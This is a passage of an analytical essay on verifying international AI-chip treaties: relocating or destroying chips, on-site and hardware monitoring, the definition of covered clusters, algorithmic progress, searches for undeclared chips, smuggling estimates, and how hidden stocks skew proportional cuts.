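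Critics object that chips are useful in a way that surplus warheads are not. A country gets no economic benefit from warheads it doesn't need for deterrence, unless it dilutes their highly enriched uranium into fuel for power plants. Even a very old GPU can do some civilian work, so destroying it is a permanent loss to the economy. Trail of Bits partly supports this objection. It calls ten-year-old server GPUs useless for machine learning, but many still work, their owners have already paid for them, and the company urges people not to throw them away.

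The objection is right about the cost, but it doesn't weaken the claim that destruction is easy to verify. How serious the cost is depends on which chips a treaty requires countries to destroy. Scrapping chips that are already useless for machine learning would cost little, but it would hardly slow AI development. To slow it, countries would have to destroy newer chips that would stay valuable for years. They would also have to measure the cut by computing capacity rather than by number of chips, because otherwise each country would hand over its oldest ones.

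Greenblatt concedes that his proposal is probably worse than a well-executed comprehensive deal, which would let chips do productive work that doesn't advance AI capabilities, such as safety research or ordinary commerce. His case therefore depends on whether governments could verify such a deal in time. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains Cankaya's draft proposal for letting adversaries verify what is happening inside a data center without trusting each other. The post asks for help developing it, so governments can't yet rely on it. If such a system might be ready within a few years, storing the newest chips would preserve much of the value that destroying them would permanently give up, but those are also the chips a government would most want to seize.

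## The case for leaving chips where they are

Moving or destroying chips burdens owners who may have broken no rule. Owners could instead declare their chips and have them monitored where they are. MIRI's plan already allows this for the largest data centers, so the dispute is mainly over smaller sites and whether anyone should have to give up working chips.

### What inspectors could check on site

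In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out how one government could check another's use of AI chips. Most of them work at RAND, an American think tank, and they interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security and hardware. They argue that a verifier has to confirm four things: that the declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that the declared data centers did no other large jobs, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. Only the last is about where chips are, and it requires the verifier to know their locations, not to move them.

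Technicians could add some of the monitoring equipment to chips already in service. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between servers, and the verifier compares it with the traffic that the declared jobs should have produced. Sensors for power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions provide a separate check. If an operator secretly ran a second job, the declared job would look oddly slow, or the chips would use more power than the declared job needed.

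Each side would worry that the other's devices were built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs and having each side scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The chips could stay where they are while recorded samples of their work go to a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and run the cluster's computers, and the monitored country would control what information leaves the building.

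The equipment has serious limits. The best taps would cover every link between chips, but some of those links are proprietary or sit in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Measuring power precisely might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide a job.

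Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government running a secret project of that size would have to keep many people quiet. But it might manage with a small, carefully vetted group, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

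Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips and their locations in under a year, and jointly monitored gates and fences around data centers in under two. They expect network equipment that limits the flow of data between small groups of chips to take one to two years. All of these measures can be used at existing data centers, and so can comparing a site's power use with the amount its declared chips should draw. That comparison works poorly where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers, share a building.

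They also describe a way to recognize permitted work without reading the operator's code every day. Inspectors would read the code once, confirm that the chips were running a particular model for users, and record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards they would only check that the pattern stayed the same. A check based only on how much of a chip's capacity was in use would be easy to fool. If training normally used 40% and inference 20%, an operator could make training look like inference by slowing it to 20%. Training would then take twice as long, but a determined government might accept that. Matching the recorded pattern would be much harder. However, inspectors who had seen the code would know valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site for a while with little contact with home.

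Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of these ratings, and they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

One clear advantage of relocating chips is that inspectors would have fewer buildings to equip and visit. Scher and Thiergart say relocation may be useful for this reason, but they don't treat it as a requirement. How much it would help depends on how small a site the treaty covers. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and 10 megawatts is enough for roughly 7,700 H100s. Most of these data centers probably held few AI chips, and there are surely more of them now, but inspectors could plausibly visit that many sites. If the threshold were 1 megawatt, there might be thousands or tens of thousands of candidate sites.

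Governments could also reduce the number of sites without forcing anyone to move. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that place their chips in large data centers. A public computing service could be cheap enough that these organizations wouldn't buy their own chips. These incentives would work for owners who care mostly about cost, but less well for those who bought chips to keep their work private.

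### Chips that report on themselves

Visits to data centers would matter less if inspectors could check remotely where chips were and what they were doing. In the simplest scheme for checking location, servers at known places send a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers time the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers together could establish the region without revealing the building. Scher and Thiergart think this would take two to four years and might work on existing hardware. But someone could extract the key and use it in another device, which could then reply from a place where the chip isn't. H100s contain such a key, but a capable government with the chip in its laboratory could probably extract it.

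Under a more ambitious design, each chip would need a license to keep running at full speed, much as Plan A's chips would need their "continue" messages. The verifier would renew the license as long as the records of the chip's work were in order. Engineers could build this into new chips. For existing chips, they could attach a small secure processor and seal it with the chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if opened. Researchers call this kind of design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Technicians would need only brief access to each chip.

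In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that a robust mechanism would take two to five years, so the early end of their range has already passed. Some of the parts existed when they wrote. NVIDIA had announced Confidential Computing, a feature that lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result. Another group had published software that produces signed records of how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute later used features of this kind to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

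That is far from a mechanism that the Chinese and American governments would trust to check each other. Baker and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the specific research problems they listed. They count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related mechanisms in 2025. At the H100's original price, even the highest total would buy only about 400 chips.

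The record of hardware security is discouraging too. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore expect mechanisms inside the chip to remain vulnerable unless there is a major effort to secure them, and they consider separate devices the better way to adapt existing hardware.

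Rapid growth in the world's stock of chips could shorten the wait for secure ones. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip made after a certain date had a secure mechanism, those chips would provide 60% of total capacity after one year and 84% after two. But the older chips would still exist, and a treaty that limited production would slow the changeover.

Scher and colleagues object that owners of hidden chips could skip the update. This is a good objection for chips already sold, but a much weaker one for future chips that stop working without a license, because an owner who ignored the verifier would lose the use of them. It is also a better reason to find the old chips than to move them. Once inspectors had found a server in an office building, technicians could fit a tap or a sealed enclosure there, if the equipment existed. The lack of that equipment is the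 better argument for relocation, at least for the next few years.

### A central register and the power of the state

Some opposition to relocation is mainly political rather than technical. A government with a list of every large cluster knows whom to pressure, and if most of the chips are in a few inspected buildings, it can shut out a company or a university by refusing a permit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own draft, conceding that centralizing AI infrastructure, monitoring training and tracking researchers could all serve authoritarian ends. Baker and colleagues warn that even verification without relocation could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and centralize power.

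MIRI replies that power would become far more concentrated without an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company, perhaps with government partners, would otherwise build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in existence, and it might be impossible to remove them. Halting development would give societies time to build institutions that could govern the technology. Scher and colleagues add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They would limit any new powers through multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency.

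The reply works well against someone who wants no treaty, but less well against someone who wants the same limits on training and would leave the chips with their owners, because that person is also trying to prevent a few people from controlling superintelligence. Of the two treaties, the one that relocates chips gives the state more power, since owners whose chips are in someone else's building can lose access to them overnight.

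Leaving chips in place wouldn't remove the danger, though. Inspectors would still need a list of sites. Licensed chips could concentrate power even more than guarded buildings, because whoever issued the licenses could switch off chips anywhere without sending anyone to the site. Baker and colleagues describe a version that avoids this. A few designated chips belonging to the monitored country would issue its licenses, and the verifier would watch all their communications. The verifier would know about every license but couldn't refuse one. This would protect owners from a foreign government, but their own government could still switch off their chips.

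Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to very large users of computing, have the trusted clusters release little more than a verdict on compliance, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. The limit to large users probably protects ordinary owners the most, since it keeps inspectors out of their buildings. It is also the measure that conflicts most sharply with the MIRI draft.

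### When monitoring in place would be enough

Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at half their rated speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run. A single site with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days at full speed. The system might therefore be adequate for a treaty with a much higher limit, such as Plan A would allow, but it would miss many violations of the MIRI draft. This problem would get worse each year as algorithms improved.

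Even at a known site, the measurements would have to be very accurate. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of the work at Colossus 2, the unexplained capacity would be nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 19 hours at full speed. Relocation wouldn't solve this, because the MIRI plan would also leave a site that large where it is.

Small sites would also have to remain relatively unimportant. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers will learn to link many clusters of around 5,000 chips or fewer for one large training run. The better this works, the more small sites inspectors would need to equip, and at some point collecting the chips would be cheaper. Some chips might have to move anyway. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where foreign inspectors would struggle to get access. A government that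 already had chips in such a facility would have to move them or ask its rival to trust its count.

Leaving chips where they are would also require a successful search for undeclared clusters, since a government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. But a treaty that moved the declared chips would require the same search.

Finally, the taps, sensors and secure processors would have to exist and withstand a state willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat them. If a treaty took effect before then, inspectors at existing sites would have to rely on registers, cameras, limits on network connections and people willing to talk. Where those weren't enough, inspectors could have the chips switched off, leaving the owners with hardware they couldn't use.

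## Which chips a treaty would cover

A treaty on AI chips has to define them. A list of products such as the H100 would be out of date within a couple of years, while a rule for anything that can run an AI model would cover phones and laptops. The MIRI draft tries to avoid both problems by limiting how much computing capacity anyone may gather outside a monitored facility.

### The definition of a covered chip cluster

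The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of total computing capacity. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

The draft also states the limit as 15,840 trillion half-precision operations a second, which is 16 times the speed of an H100, and as 253,440 units of Total Processing Performance (TPP). TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

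TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that a chip performs without skipping zeros. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, and 16 H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440. On 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about twice as many steps a second, so its TPP stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at another precision.

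Two servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips, so the rule does not cover them. If a third server were in the same building, the rule would cover all 24 chips. The draft's other examples are NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (72 chips in one rack), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips, and every supercomputer.

American export controls also use TPP, but they apply it to each chip separately. The rules of October 2023 set their main threshold at 4,800 TPP, a little under a third of an H100's, and NVIDIA designed a weaker chip, the H20, to sell in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H20 as the former upper limit on what Chinese firms could legally buy. It cites an estimate that the H200, which a newer American policy lets them buy, is six times as powerful as the H20.

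A per-chip rule is convenient for exporters, who can check a chip's data sheet without knowing what the customer already owns. But customers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Under the MIRI definition, roughly 100 H20s in one building would be a covered cluster. The drawback of a cluster rule is that someone has to know where the chips are and how they are connected, which is hard for small clusters.

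### Why the draft says 16

The number comes mainly from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run would achieve half of an H100's rated 8-bit speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where a developer needs approval, in 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is forbidden, in 731 days. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer can't halve the total by using lower-precision numbers.

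The owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the lower limit easily but would need two years to exceed the upper one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a run of that length unprecedented and says somebody might detect it. Scher and colleagues think the models that 16 chips can train in a realistic time probably pose little risk, as long as the treaty also bans research into better algorithms.

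MIRI also wanted a limit that ordinary people wouldn't cross by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. MIRI concedes in its post on thresholds that even a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It uses the same number for the same reasons, and both drafts allow it to be lowered to 8.

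The two-year figure applies only to training a new model from scratch. Further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A person with 16 hidden chips who wanted a more capable model would probably start from one of these, so the limit protects less well against further training.

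### How better algorithms lower a safe limit

The calculation holds only as long as training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for training falls by two-thirds each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, the limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall by two-thirds each year to give the same protection, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and about 1 after two and a half.

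The table gives training times at half the rated 8-bit speed. The last column shows how long a cluster would need, after three years of threefold progress, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 10 hours |
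| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 4.3 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 27 days |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 1.2 years |

Progress may be faster than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fit a trend to the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached a given ability with the least computation, and estimated that the computation needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At that pace, a single H100 could do what 16 do now after eight months to a year. The estimate includes improvements made after the initial training, which the 2024 study mostly left out. It could be too high because developers increasingly tune new models to the benchmarks used for the comparison. Some newer models also do more computation when they answer a question, which a count of training FLOP misses.

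Other estimates mostly fall in between or agree with the older figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models and found a median reduction of about tenfold a year, but the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twofold to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a threefold annual fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold.

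There is also some evidence that small developers benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for large models. This is only limited reassurance for a treaty, because one H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds and the draft is concerned with runs at least a million times larger.

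The draft deals with the problem partly by banning research that would make training more efficient. Developers who need approval for a run could use only methods on an approved list, so that inspectors would notice new ones. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data rather than new algorithms. The draft's definition of training methods also includes selecting and generating data, but inspectors may find an unusually good dataset harder to recognize than an unfamiliar algorithm.

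If progress continued anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately reduce the permitted cluster size in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A sudden advance would be the hardest case. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. After another advance of that size, about two chips could do what 16 chips, the treaty's limit, could do before, possibly before anyone outside the laboratory that made the advance knew about it.

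### The objection that 16 is far too low

One reader of the draft pointed out that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 16-bit speed would need nearly 2,000 years for such a run. The reader proposed a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to train a frontier model even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. Existing law is also much more permissive than the draft. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶.

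The drafters replied that most of the disagreement is about the training limit. They want to prevent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the reader's figure. They would also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the time a run takes. With 64 chips, an unmonitored owner could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. A treaty that raised the cluster limit to 64 would therefore have to accept larger secret runs or find another way to stop them.

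MIRI's post on thresholds explains that the training limit is low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher, and current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. Developers also learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. MIRI would prefer a limit on abilities but settles for computation because inspectors can measure it in advance. MIRI expects an agreement to take effect one or two years after the post was written, by which time better algorithms would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more powerful. At 22-fold progress a year, which is within MIRI's range, a run of that size could match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model after two years.

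This is a good answer to the claim that today's largest models show what is safe, but it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The reader's tenfold allowance would last about two years at the older rate and less than a year at MIRI's newer rate. If a ban on research began soon and worked, 64 chips might be reasonable, and governments would have fewer small owners to find, but neither number would stay low enough for long if the ban failed.

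Another critic worries that training a superintelligence could take far less computation than MIRI assumes. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough, one H100 could do it in a little over a day, and no rule about clusters would help. MIRI acknowledges that its thresholds are a gamble that existing algorithms aren't that efficient.

### Loose chips and training over long distances

To catch anyone building a cluster from loose chips, governments would watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It is harder to catch someone who keeps many small sets of chips in different places and connects them over the internet. This was already forbidden, because the original definition covered chips networked to work together, but if inspectors found one set, its owner could claim that it had nothing to do with any other. The drafters relied on the limit of 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than nearly all home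 internet connections and slower than the links inside AI data centers. Developers had generally considered ordinary connections too slow for training large models.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that defining covered clusters by computing capacity alone wasn't enough, so MIRI added memory to the definition. The researcher reviewed published experiments on distributed training, in which separate groups of chips each work on part of the data, and built a simulator to estimate how well the methods would work at larger scales. A cluster is now covered if it has more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Owners of chips with twice as much memory as an H100 could therefore keep only eight together.

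MIRI says the change closes the loophole. By its own estimate, though, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. A rich government might pay that. The number of sites is probably the bigger obstacle, because the operation would need tens of thousands of them, and any technician who visited one might report it. These estimates come from a simulation that extends to scales nobody has tried. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise recommends limits on both memory and computing capacity, combined with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. The draft treaty would also ban research into distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities.

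### Gaming cards, inference chips and mixed buildings

The draft defines AI chips as specialized circuits designed primarily for AI, and adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. It leaves the exact definition to an annex. Gaming cards are the obvious difficulty, because the best ones can train models even though they are slower than an H100 and have much less memory. If each card had a third of an H100's speed, 49 of them in one room would exceed the computing limit. An internet café with 50 good gaming computers could then be a covered chip cluster, which is surely unintended.

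The new memory limit makes the wording of the annex more important. Forty cards with 32 gigabytes each would reach the 1,280-gigabyte limit before they reached the limit on speed. MIRI's post describes the rule as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind used in data center chips, but the amended definition refers to accelerator memory. Gaming cards use a different kind of memory, which would count only under the broader wording. The narrower wording would spare most gamers, but people could also build secret clusters from cards whose memory didn't count.

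The limit also counts chips designed for inference. The draft mostly permits running finished models, so a negotiator might want to exempt these chips. That would be safe only if they couldn't also train models, which depends partly on how their owner connects them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* finds support, including from its own simple experiments, for the assumption that large-scale training needs sustained, fast communication among many chips while inference needs much less. It names better distributed training as the main threat to that assumption. Slow connections could therefore be a better reason for lighter treatment than an inference label, but it is uncertain how long that will remain true.

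Many buildings hold AI chips alongside ordinary servers, and some hold powerful computers that do no AI work. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they would include any hardware above the limit that an owner could configure to train or run AI models. Owners would have to declare a supercomputer that forecasts the weather, and perhaps a military or intelligence data center. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. It would also let the technical body restrict the numerical precision of a computer's operations. This could help to distinguish scientific simulations, many of which need high precision, from AI training, which can use low precision. Scher and colleagues admit that special treatment for some sites could weaken the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

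## Finding, moving and housing the chips that already exist

Once negotiators have agreed which clusters a treaty covers, each government has to find the ones on its territory and convince other governments that it hasn't missed or hidden any. Scher and colleagues treat these as separate problems in an appendix to their draft. A government can order its citizens to report their chips, but a foreign verifier has to allow for the government lying.

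### The search

The search in the appendix starts by requiring every owner of a covered cluster to declare it to the national authorities. They would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a university had bought 400 chips but declared only 200, someone would visit. Foreign inspectors would check only samples of the records. Scher and colleagues think even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a channel that left a trace.

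Electricity use gives a second, independent check. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server and the cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs around 130 megawatts. Satellites can see the substation, heavy transmission lines and cooling equipment that such a site requires. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. It might also hide the chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, so inspectors would visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants to check that nobody had converted them.

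Investigators would also interview people who build and run data centers, including cooling technicians, hardware vendors and AI researchers. Physical inspection would then confirm or rule out suspicions raised by the other methods.

The table gives Scher and colleagues' ratings for each method. The first rating in each cell is for a government searching its own territory and the second is for foreign verifiers. "High" means very useful and "some" means useful but unreliable. The electricity figures assume 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

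| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity needed | 130 MW | 13 MW | 1.3 MW | 130 kW |
| Mandatory reporting | High / high | High / high | High / high | High / high |
| Sales records | High / high | High / high | High / high | Some / high |
| Inspections | High / high | High / high | High / high | High / high |
| Interviews | High / some | High / some | High / some | High / some |
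| Satellites and aircraft | High / high | High / high | Some / some | None / none |
| Power monitoring | Some / high | Some / high | None / none | None / none |
| Whistleblowers | Some / high | Some / high | Some / high | Some / high |

Search methods that don't depend on anyone's cooperation stop working somewhere as sites shrink from 10,000 chips to 1,000. The notes published by If Anyone Builds It similarly describe sites with 100,000 chips as hard to hide and say intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. According to the notes, detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips and will likely become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial building, so satellites can't pick it out.

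For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rely more on police work and paying people. Officials could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, watch repair shops and smuggling networks, and offer to buy chips outright. They could also require a firmware update that reports a chip's location and bundle it with security patches, so that owners who refused the update would miss the patches. These methods would probably catch a company avoiding paperwork, but they would do little against a government that controlled the police.

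The ratings are judgments, since nobody has carried out such a search. The high rating for mandatory reporting is particularly generous when the verifier is foreign, because a dishonest government could report the wrong number. Reporting helps a foreign verifier only if it can check the report against sales records, interviews or intelligence.

Scher and colleagues also expect the search to secure most chips quickly, though registering most clusters will take much longer. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, and they fit it to the data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their conclusion about large sites is probably right. The number of chips in small clusters, which determines how much hardware would have to move, is much less certain because there is little public data on those clusters.

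### How many chips the search would miss

Plan A's search would use much the same records as MIRI's. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's designers estimate the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The designers explain this estimate in a supplement about covert projects.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the supplement's central estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The designers are 80% confident in that range. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

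These percentages are shares of the world's capacity, not China's. About 10% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, so 1.4% of the world's total would equal about 14% of China's. The supplement's figures don't support Astral Codex Ten's claim that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in whitesites. A hidden stock of 1.5% of China's chips would be about 0.15% of the world's, close to the bottom of the range.

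The same reader gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is about 0.75% of the total, or 7.5% of China's stock if China still holds 10% of the world's chips. One of the designers replied that the 1.5 million doesn't yet allow for the chance that the United States detects the project. He also wrote that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

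Smuggling gives some evidence about how well governments track chips today. Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the highest-performance chips and has by default refused licenses for China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Many of the chips that still reached China traveled under false paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled, and its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

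The first estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists claim went missing on the way to legitimate customers. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's researchers lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it because they think only about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. They based that guess partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, and gives a median of 700,000.

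The two results are close, but each has a wide range. The first depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody can measure directly. If investigators caught only 10% of the diverted chips, the true total would be two and a half times as high as if they caught 25%.

The largest cases also show how inspections can fail. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The count didn't establish where the other 50,000 were, and the allegation that they went to China remains unproven. Even when chips are found, a single visit can show only that they were in a building on that day. NVIDIA had to inspect the installation of a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company because the order was so large, but Epoch still lists its 2,400 chips among those allegedly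 smuggled.

Smuggling also pays well compared with what governments spend on stopping it. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank that published the 2024 report on chip security, found that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice the annual enforcement budget of the American export-control agency. A treaty's inspectors would need far more money than that agency has had.

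A treaty might make smuggled chips easier to find. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, so their owners could report them to Beijing without admitting a crime at home. The Chinese government could therefore probably find many of them if it wanted to. American officials would have much more trouble checking whether it had found them, because these chips have the least reliable sales records.

Huawei's chips are also hard to count from abroad, and analysts disagree about how many it can make from parts it obtained before US sanctions stopped TSMC from supplying it. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* describes an estimate from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by CSIS, another Washington think tank. CSIS's government sources believed that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces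 of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 million would make 1 million chips. About 75% survived final assembly, which leaves 750,000.

IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts TSMC's production for Huawei at more than three million. If those were all dies of the same kind, the same arithmetic would give more than 1.1 million finished chips. Analysts often compare the 910C to the H100, and on that basis the difference of about 375,000 chips would have more than four times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger. US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That estimate covers only annual output, so it is consistent with a larger stockpile of dies. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss any dies still waiting for assembly.

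### What an undercount does to a proportional cut

Hidden chips matter more when a treaty destroys the others. Let *h* be the hidden share of a country's chips and *f* the share of the declared chips that it destroys. The declared chips start at 1 − *h*, and after the cut (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*) of them are left. The hidden chips are all still there, so the share of the original stock that remains is

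(1 − *f*)(1 − *h*) + *h* = (1 − *f*) + *fh*

The second form separates the share the country is meant to keep, 1 − *f*, from the error caused by hidden chips, *fh*. With a 90% cut and 5% hidden, the country keeps 14.5% of its chips instead of 10%, and more than a third of what it keeps is hidden. The table gives the remaining share for several combinations of *f* and *h*. The 1.5% column uses Plan A's headline figure, and the 14% column uses what the top of its range would be if all the hidden chips came out of China's present share.

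| Cut in declared chips | Intended remainder | 1.5% hidden | 5% hidden | 14% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 14.9% |

A small error in counting a country's chips hardly matters after a 50% cut, but after a 99% cut it can decide which country is ahead. Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's capacity and China has 10%, and that China hides chips worth 1.4% of the world's total while the United States hides nothing. The American advantage starts at about seven to one. If both destroy 90% of their declared chips, it falls to about three to one. If both destroy 99%, the United States keeps 0.7% of the original world total and China keeps 1.5%, so China would have twice the American capacity until someone rebuilt.

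This is a serious problem for Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry, but a small one for a version of Greenblatt's deal in which each side destroys half its chips. Greenblatt guesses that intelligence agencies can estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, which would be accurate enough for a 50% cut. With a 90% cut, a government that hid as many chips as that margin allows could keep nearly 50% more than the treaty intended.

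Negotiators could try to correct for hidden chips by basing cuts on the estimated total instead of the declared one. If each country could keep 10% of its chips, and the United States believed China had 100 but China declared 95, China would have to destroy all but 5 of its declared chips, on the assumption that it was hiding another 5. But if the declaration was honest, China would be left with about half the chips it was entitled to, and it would have good reason to expect such errors. The correction also fails when the hidden share is larger than the share a country is allowed to keep. A country hiding 14% of its stock can't reach a 10% target even if it destroys every chip it has declared.

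### What moving a cluster involves

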